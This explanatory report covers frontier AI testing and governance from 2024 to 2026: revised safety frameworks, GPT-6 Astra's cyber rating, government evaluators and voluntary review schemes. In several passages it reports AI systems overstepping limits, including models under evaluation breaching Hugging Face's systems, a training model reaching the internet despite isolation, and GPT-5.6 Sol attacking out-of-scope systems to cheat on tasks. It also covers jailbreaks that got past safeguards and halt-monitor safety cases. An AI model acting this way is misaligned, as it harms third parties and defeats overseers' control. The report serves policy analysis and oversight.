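Anthropic gave three reasons when it announced the new version. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models had appeared by the time the trial ended. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, no company could put the strictest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic also argued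 that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development.

Two narrower commitments to delay remain in the July 2026 edition. Under the first, if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, it will delay as needed to match them.

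These conditions will seldom be met. Anthropic calls a model highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research, so neither commitment would cover a model whose only danger was helping people make weapons. Anthropic would also have to know much about competitors' unreleased models, and it admits that it often won't. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the choice to its managers. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that competitors are creating anyway.

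According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had already defended revising such policies. He compared if-then commitments to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it finds problems. On this view, critics should ask how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. This argument supports the October 2024 changes well, because Anthropic had learned something about testing, but it is less convincing for the February 2026 change, which Anthropic made partly because its competitors had not bound themselves. The removal is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which make no exception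 for competition.

### OpenAI's changing rules

OpenAI loosened its own release rule in April 2025, when it published the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*:

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main hazards | Computer attacks; weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; computer attacks; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
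| Release | Only if the safeguarded model scores medium or lower | If a model reaches High, only after OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risks |
| Further development | Only if the safeguarded model scores high or lower | If a model reaches Critical, only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks during development |

The 2023 rule set a target that testers could check by running the same evaluations on the safeguarded model and seeing whether the score had fallen to medium. Under the 2025 rule, OpenAI has to judge whether the remaining risk is small enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but like the internal reviewer under M-25-21, it can object without having a veto. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

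Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The Decoder adds the condition that the change must not increase the overall level of risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address it through its terms of service and usage monitoring.

OpenAI also redefined a critical cyber capability. In 2023, one way for a model to reach that level was to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. The definition OpenAI applied in 2026 replaces "all software projects" with "many hardened real-world critical systems", meaning systems specially protected against attack. A less capable model can meet the new definition, so the framework is stricter in this respect. The change is sensible because a model could do enormous damage well before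 it could break into all the world's software.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. This gap mattered by August 2026, when OpenAI was deciding what to do with a model that might be at the Critical level. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said that month that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

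Some governments, including California, New York and the European Union, now require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for such requirements. It says that the company will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

### GPT-6 Astra from evaluation to release

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down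 Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, limits on network access and better protection of the model weights among the measures.

OpenAI made the finding final on 1 September, in its *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's summary of what Astra can do follows the first condition, but with the slightly weaker phrase "without a person guiding each step" in place of "without human intervention".

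OpenAI gave three pieces of evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Finally, experts tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found and exploited unknown flaws in both.

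Readers can check only part of this. The threshold is public, so anyone can compare it with the evidence, but one browser, one operating system and one browser component are not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI did not name the browser or operating system used in the expert tests, or say how much the experts helped. It had good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws. Outsiders can repeat the public benchmark, but OpenAI's results came from a version with fewer restrictions than the one most customers get. OpenAI promised more detail in the system card at launch.

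The gap matters less than it might seem, because OpenAI was arguing that its own product was dangerous, and it lost time and sales as a result of the finding. Some critics would reply that a reputation for dangerous power also helps sell AI. The claim that the safeguards were good enough deserves more suspicion, since it allowed the release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

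A determined attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would get past the model's refusals at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.915^20 ≈ 0.83

Real attempts are not independent, and when the model does not refuse, its reply may still be useless to an attacker. OpenAI also monitors accounts for signs of abuse and uses separate filters. But the calculation shows that refusals alone could not justify the release. OpenAI's announcement gives no combined figure for all the safeguards, and no number for what would count as having "sufficiently" minimised the risk.

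OpenAI also tested Astra's own conduct. It set up simulated tasks, some of them impossible, in which a model could cheat by attacking systems outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests where it was told to develop attacks, and Astra never did.

OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, though OpenAI planned to extend this access to more people who defend computer systems. Everyone else got a version with tighter limits. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating, whose main effects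 were a delay of several weeks, more safeguards and restricted access.

### Deciding not to release a model

OSTP wanted the possible outcomes of testing to include a decision not to deploy. The clearest recent example among frontier models is Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October 2026. In late September the company shelved the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back because it needed "more time to meet our safety standards". This wording suggests that the release is delayed and may yet happen.

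OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was at the highest level of cyber capability, because it trusted the model and its safeguards. It called this version its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best did what its developers intended. It then held back the next version, reportedly because it did not trust how that version behaved, rather than because it had reached a new level of capability. Developers can evidently learn little about a new version from a good result for the previous one.

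Outsiders cannot tell how often developers decide not to deploy a model. OpenAI publishes its evaluation findings with each frontier model release, so a model it never releases may leave no public record. One unreleased model played a key part in the harm described below, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated it without naming it. Under the 2022 principle, an organisation would report its test results whenever possible. Reports of decisions not to deploy would be especially useful to other developers, who could learn which faults to look for.

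### Harm during testing

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating internally harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* stressed that the public had no access to the versions involved. OpenAI did not learn what had happened until a week later, according to Fortune. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

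Most pre-deployment testing is based on the assumption that a system can do little harm before it is deployed. For example, a hospital puts no patient at risk by running a sepsis model on old records. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the July incident was more like a new aircraft falling out of the sky on a test flight and hitting people who were not passengers. Testing under the frameworks adds to this danger because evaluators reduce a model's safeguards to learn what it can do. Business Standard's *AGI safety paradox* reports that OpenAI acknowledged doing so in the July case.

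OpenAI's framework was poorly designed for this kind of harm because its April 2025 rule on minimising risks during development applied only to models at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not yet classified any model as Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accepted that developing and testing models internally carries growing risks and promised stronger safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI had paused some frontier training for two weeks to secure its systems, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

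The new precautions soon failed in part. On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access despite its isolation, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Four days before the incident, OpenAI had published rules for disclosing cases of its models acting in unintended ways, along with six previously unreported cases. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that critics had accused the company of disclosing earlier incidents too slowly.

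### Three reviews and the safety case

By November 2026 OpenAI had divided a model's life into three stages and required a safety review before a model could move to the next one:

- In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments with no live internet access. It relies mainly on this isolation and on monitoring, because it does not yet know how the model will behave. It also sets its strongest models to try to break out of the same environments.
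- In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. The model may then reach the wider internet, staff messages, code and company infrastructure, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own conduct and on real-time monitoring.
- In external deployment, people outside the company get access.

This arrangement treats a company's use of its own model as a deployment. That fits the definitions OSTP used in 2022, since an employee who lets a model edit the company's code is using an automated system, whether or not customers can buy the model. Anthropic has moved in the same direction, but with a looser deadline. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than its earlier models, and staff may have been using the model for weeks by then.

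OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every OpenAI research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case.

For a training run, the claim might be that the model cannot harm anyone outside the company. The argument could be that the run has no internet connection, and that a second system monitors the model and can halt the run in time. The evidence would include other models' failed escape attempts, the monitor's record of catching staged misbehaviour, and the time a halt takes. Raj gives a maximum of 35 seconds between the instruction to stop and the last output. A reviewer could accept all of this and still object that a fast model can do damage in 35 seconds.

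A safety case is closer to the 2022 principle than a capability threshold is, because it covers one use in one setting and must be revised when either changes. It also suits developers whose thresholds have become hard to apply. Anthropic now asks for "a strong argument" at each of its thresholds instead of a fixed list of safeguards. However, an argument has no score, so two competent reviewers can disagree about the same one, and the conclusion depends heavily on who reviews it.

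At OpenAI, the reviewers are mostly insiders. The Safety Advisory Group may review decisions to move a model to the next stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Ashootosh Chand, a partner at the accounting firm Grant Thornton Bharat, told Business Standard that developers are often best placed to understand how their models can fail, but that there is an inherent tension when the same company creates a product and certifies its safety. Developers' knowledge of their own models is the best argument for self-assessment, but OpenAI weakened that argument in July 2026, when it took a week to discover what its own models had done.

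Anthropic largely concedes the objection, writing in its current policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's and that third parties should ideally decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Until then, it promises outside review of its risk reports in limited circumstances, mainly when the report involves a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. But they normally receive the report only after the chief executive has approved it, and they cannot stop a release.

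## 2024 to 2026: government and outside evaluators of frontier models

Anthropic wrote that third parties should ideally judge developers' safety arguments. A US government body within NIST could do some of this, but its staff see a model before release only if the developer agrees. The body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. It published detailed test results in 2024 but had stopped doing so by August 2026.

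### Two joint tests in 2024

In August 2024 the institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release and suggest safety improvements. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Jackson (2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding, so either company could presumably have stopped cooperating without penalty.

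NIST said the evaluations would build on Executive Order 14110 and the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, and did not mention the Blueprint. The institute's work therefore descends from the July 2023 commitments through section 4 of the order, not from the Blueprint through section 10.1.

The institute and its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute, jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards.

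In many of the tests the model worked as an agent. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the process as a loop in their technical report on Claude. The testers sent the model a task, a list of software tools and a record of its steps so far. The model proposed an action, the testers' software carried it out in an isolated virtual computer, and the result went into the next prompt. This continued until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. The testers first practised on a separate set of tasks so that they could fix faulty prompts that would have made the model look weaker than it was.

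They compared the new model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*:

| Test | Testers | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% is the best human result) | US | 57% | 48% |
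| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps are tiny. In the first row, the new model solved 13 challenges and the best of the others solved 14.

The American testers assessed the model's biology skills with multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research, which human experts had also answered. Without tools, the model did much worse than the experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With bioinformatics software, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Beating experts would count in favour of a hospital's software, but here it was a reason for concern because the same skills could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen.

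The clearest finding was that jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's refusals, worked. Most of the publicly available ones that the American testers tried succeeded, and the British testers, who added their own, could routinely get round the safeguards. Anthropic received the institutes' initial findings before it released the model. NIST pointed out that other models had the same weakness and that developers have further ways to prevent misuse. The institutes set no standard for the model to pass, and they warned readers not to treat the results as showing whether the model was safe or appropriate to release.

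The second joint test, of OpenAI's o1 (released on 5 December 2024), covered the same areas except safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report testing an early version that did not have all the protections planned for the public one. It also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers worked around these faults, but thought a version that was better at using tools might have scored higher.

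The American testers gave each model ten attempts at each of the 40 hacking challenges. o1 solved 45 per cent of them at least once, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model, or 18 challenges against 14. The testers expressed their uncertainty as a standard error, which indicates how much a score might have changed with a different selection of challenges. For o1's score it is roughly

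√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.08

or 8 percentage points, nearly as much as the 10-point difference. The comparison is somewhat firmer than this suggests because every model attempted the same challenges. The British results were less flattering to o1, which solved 79 per cent of the challenges rated for technical non-experts, while the best earlier model solved 90 per cent.

Both reports say that the testers' access was limited, but neither says how long it lasted. Both also acknowledge that more time and resources would have allowed firmer conclusions, and that ordinary users would probably discover techniques the testers had missed. The institutes published their methods and most of their scores, although the British institute withheld its biology results for Claude. The Claude results came out four weeks after the model's release, so the public could not use them to object beforehand, but they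 could still help customers who were deciding whether to use it.

### CAISSI in November 2026

By November 2026 the testing body was much weaker, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government had hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In August Congress began asking why the centre no longer published its reports on the safety of AI systems. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

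The White House had also become more involved in the centre's work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. If the report is right, the head of the office that wrote the Blueprint is now involved in testing frontier models, but this reflects who holds the job in 2026 and is not evidence that the testing derives from the Blueprint.

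Critics fear that officials so close to the president could alter the centre's findings or play them down to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that the move might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and although a well-funded centre would run better tests, the public could not tell whether anyone had altered or played down the results unless the centre published them.

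Some work still reaches the public through a partner. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre. It has 600 questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. By Scale's figures, the models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale's head of policy said that the government had to do the analysis and make the policy decisions. The benchmark gives the centre a new tool but does not replace the reports on individual models that the centre used to publish.

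### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had delayed it, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out computer attacks. It also required them to design a framework under which developers could volunteer their models for review.

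A developer training a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether the model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides after consulting other officials. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

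The 30 days are a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. They come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order says that section 3, which sets up the review, does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

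*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a White House official as saying that the agencies finished the framework by their deadline. Some developers had started cooperating earlier. On 30 June the White House chief of staff thanked companies for helping with access to advanced models and tests of their guardrails.

Executive Orders 14110 and 14409 take nearly opposite approaches to frontier testing:

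| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Biological weapons, computer attacks, use of tools, self-copying | Computer attacks |
| Models covered | At first, those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
| Duty on developers | Compulsory reports | None |
| Who tests | The developer | The government |
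| Results | Sent to the government, with no duty to publish | Classified process; assessments shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Approval before release | Not required | Not required |

The newer order covers fewer hazards and is voluntary for developers, but it has two advantages. Officials can examine the model itself, whereas section 4 of the older order gave them only the developer's account of its own tests. The threshold also depends on what a model can do rather than how much computing went into it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also describes a shift in focus from AI safety under the older order to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

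CAISI has only a small part in this. The order tells the agencies to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, about the framework, but it does not list either official among those the NSA director should consult when designating a model. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. This slightly overstates the director's power, since several agencies share the work of building the benchmark, but all of them are inside the government.

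Liu proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors and having NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from developers, so they have no stake in whether a model is designated. But they work for the defence department, so they would be less independent of the officials whose work they checked than of developers.

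Lawyers and journalists have also questioned whether the review is really voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications". TechTarget asked whether a company bidding for government contracts would feel free to refuse the review.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government soon showed that it could compel companies anyway. In early June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of companies. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that any foreign person would need an export licence to use either model, even inside the United States, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's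 own foreign employees, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic said it effectively had to switch Fable 5 off for everyone.

The dispute concerned a jailbreak. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic disputed the jailbreak's importance, writing in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the technique had allowed only routine defensive security work. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reports that the company had already argued that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every company this way.

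Anthropic had a reasonable point, since the institutes' testers had routinely broken through Claude's safeguards in 2024 and nobody recalled that model. But the same weakness matters more when a model is better at hacking, so what the jailbreak unlocked is important. The two sides gave incompatible accounts of that. According to Just Security, the government had not published its order, the reason for it or its legal basis, so outsiders had little evidence for choosing between the accounts.

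Anthropic trained a new classifier, a separate filter that checks requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. CAISI researchers took part in the testing. Anthropic expected the classifier to flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often, according to CyberScoop. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, though Mythos 5 returned only for vetted American organisations.

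This outcome is close to something OSTP had wanted from testing. A fault was found after release, the model was withdrawn, and the developer reduced the risk before bringing it back. An official also had the power to insist on this, which OSTP had not been able to offer. But the process was poor. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not carried out a review and that the law did not require one. Harvard Law Review published an argument that export rules fit the case badly because Anthropic's users receive a model's answers, not the model itself.

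The lack of published reasons was especially damaging because Trump had ordered federal agencies earlier that year to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company asked for limits on military use of its models. That dispute may have had nothing to do with the suspension, but companies and customers who suspected a grudge had no document to check. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, called the episode "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure, as the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

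### Embedded evaluators and the September accord

In September 2026, two developers promised to give outside evaluators earlier access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

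An embedded evaluator could see things that a government tester who receives a nearly finished model would miss. When OpenAI's models harmed Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was still evaluating them internally, so a review just before release would have come too late. An evaluator who works beside the developers for months can also learn how they choose their tests and which results worry them.

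The weakness is that the companies, as Associated Press points out, can limit evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. Evaluators who hope to keep working at a company also have a reason to avoid embarrassing it, and may come to share its staff's assumptions after months in the same meetings. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, told Associated Press that the arrangement leaves the government's testers with an unclear mission if the largest companies hire their own evaluators.

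On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. In November the administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies, though Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

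An evaluator might, for example, try to get a model to write a computer attack. An auditor might instead check whether the company ran the evaluations it promised, recorded the results accurately and told the board. Such an audit would be valuable because a company can have excellent rules and ignore them, but a company could pass with weak tests as long as it carried them out properly. Financial auditors also depend on fees from the companies they check, but securities law regulates their independence, whereas the accord is not law.

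### State rules on outside assessment

California put a mild form of outside assessment into law in 2025. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and mitigations. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report to what extent third-party evaluators were involved.

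SB 53 does not require a developer to hire an outside evaluator, give it any particular access or follow its advice. A developer could comply by reporting that no outsider had tested its model. Even that would help customers and legislators, who would otherwise have to guess whether anyone had. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents the law as a way of producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it, while public bodies gain powers to check their claims. The report adds that California needs more capacity for evaluation, since officials cannot verify much without people who know how to test a model.

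The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028. This requirement may matter more than the September accord, which is voluntary and which companies can therefore leave. The value of the audits will depend on who chooses the auditors, what the auditors may see and how much they may publish.

The Congressional Research Service mentions a bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require pre-deployment evaluation of certain models. For now, the federal government relies on voluntary reviews.

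### Access, secrecy and researchers' protection

OSTP's conditions for independent evaluators, which it wrote for systems like the sepsis model, make a hard test for these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Timely access | Unfiltered access | Protection against withdrawal | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests of 2024 | Before release, for a limited period; o1 was an early version | Partial: agents and tools, but no stated right to the full system | None, since the memoranda were not binding | Mostly, after release |
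| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before release to partners | For the government and developer to arrange | None, since developers volunteer | Not required; the benchmarks are classified |
| Embedded evaluators | Possibly from early in development | At the developer's discretion | None in law | At the developer's discretion |
| SB 53 | Not required | Not required | None | Developers disclose how far outsiders took part |

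Every arrangement in the table fails the third condition, as does the September accord. OSTP wanted nobody to revoke access without a verified justification, but in each case the developer can decline, end or never begin the evaluation. Making access a condition of release would solve this, though an official would then have to decide how much access is enough, and a slow evaluator could delay a harmless model.

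Developers have some good reasons for restricting what evaluators see and publish. Model weights and training methods are valuable, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. The Congressional Research Service warns that if federal agencies collect sensitive details about many models, their computers become an attractive target for attackers. Executive Order 14409 therefore allows conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

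Some findings are dangerous to publish. A report that explained exactly how a model had helped produce a pathogen would also help readers who wanted to make one. Keeping test questions secret also protects the tests. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the particular questions without gaining the general skill, and that a trustworthy test needs questions the models have never seen.

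These reasons justify withholding details more than they justify withholding results. In 2024 the two institutes published scores, methods and limitations, but not the British institute's private hacking challenges. NIST reported that jailbreaks usually worked but did not publish instructions for using them. An agency with a classified benchmark could similarly announce that it had tested a model, how long it spent testing, and whether the developer had fixed the main problems. Even naming a covered model might help a spy choose what to steal, but developers often announce their strongest models' hacking abilities themselves, as OpenAI did with Astra.

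Evaluators of AI agents need more access than evaluators of other AI systems. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is correct may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, so the tester needs a record of every step. A developer that supplies only final answers may unintentionally conceal such a mistake.

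Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion, and that this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Executive Order 14409 supports his view, since its classified process measures only cyber capabilities. Secrecy is easier to defend for a new method of attack than for evidence that a model treats one group of customers worse than another. No federal arrangement described here would produce such evidence of unequal treatment.

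OSTP's list of independent evaluators also included journalists and university researchers. Most of them have no agreement with a developer and test models through ordinary accounts. A researcher who tries to get past a model's safeguards may break the terms of service, which could lead to a suspended account or, at worst, a lawsuit.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows agreed rules for disclosing flaws. Developers would also protect these researchers from losing their accounts, for instance by letting an independent body vet researchers or review suspensions. Vetting would screen out some attackers who claimed to be researchers, and the legal promise would cover only people who followed the disclosure rules.

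A company's promise is still weaker than a legal right, because the company could change its terms after an embarrassing finding. Executive Order 14409 offers researchers no protection. It directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and makes no exception for good-faith testing. Prosecutors are unlikely to target a researcher who only questions a chatbot, but the risk is greater for one whose test agent unintentionally gets into a third party's website.

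## What the two kinds of test can and cannot show

Even an outside evaluator with all the access OSTP wanted would have to decide what to measure. The 2022 principle and today's frontier-model testing lead to different choices on almost every point:

| | 2022 principle | Frontier-model testing |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | A system in a particular use | A general-purpose model, usually before release |
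| Hazard | Errors, misuse and other foreseeable harm | Mainly weapons, cyberattacks and models acting outside human control |
| People protected | Those the system affects, including non-users | The public at large |
| Baseline | Existing human performance | What people can do without the model, or a capability threshold |
| Test conditions | As close as possible to deployment | Question sets, simulated tasks and attempts to elicit the worst behaviour |
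| Evaluator | Developer or operator, with independent confirmation | Mostly the developer, with outsiders by agreement |
| Publicity | Public whenever possible | Partial, with some results secret |
| Consequence of failure | No deployment, or withdrawal | More safeguards, delay or restricted access; occasionally no release |
| Monitoring | Of performance and harm, for as long as the system is in use | Mainly for misuse, after release |

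Researchers have produced useful evidence on two of these rows, the baseline and the test conditions. They have also debated whether red-teaming can replace a broader assessment.

### Matching a human or helping one

The 2022 principle uses human performance as its baseline, while frontier testers often measure uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a user gains from a frontier model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want developers to make uplift tests standard practice and to count only what the model adds "beyond what conventional tools already enable".

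A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A chatbot that knows less virology than a professor falls short of the human baseline, but it could still help a beginner a great deal. Another chatbot might outscore the professor and be of little use to the beginner, who has no lab experience and can't tell good advice from bad.

Many of the tests that companies publish involve no human user. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically graded question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI values these benchmarks because they are the only evaluations that outsiders can easily compare between companies and over time. But a high score doesn't show how much a person could do with the model's knowledge. The post *AI companies'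 eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

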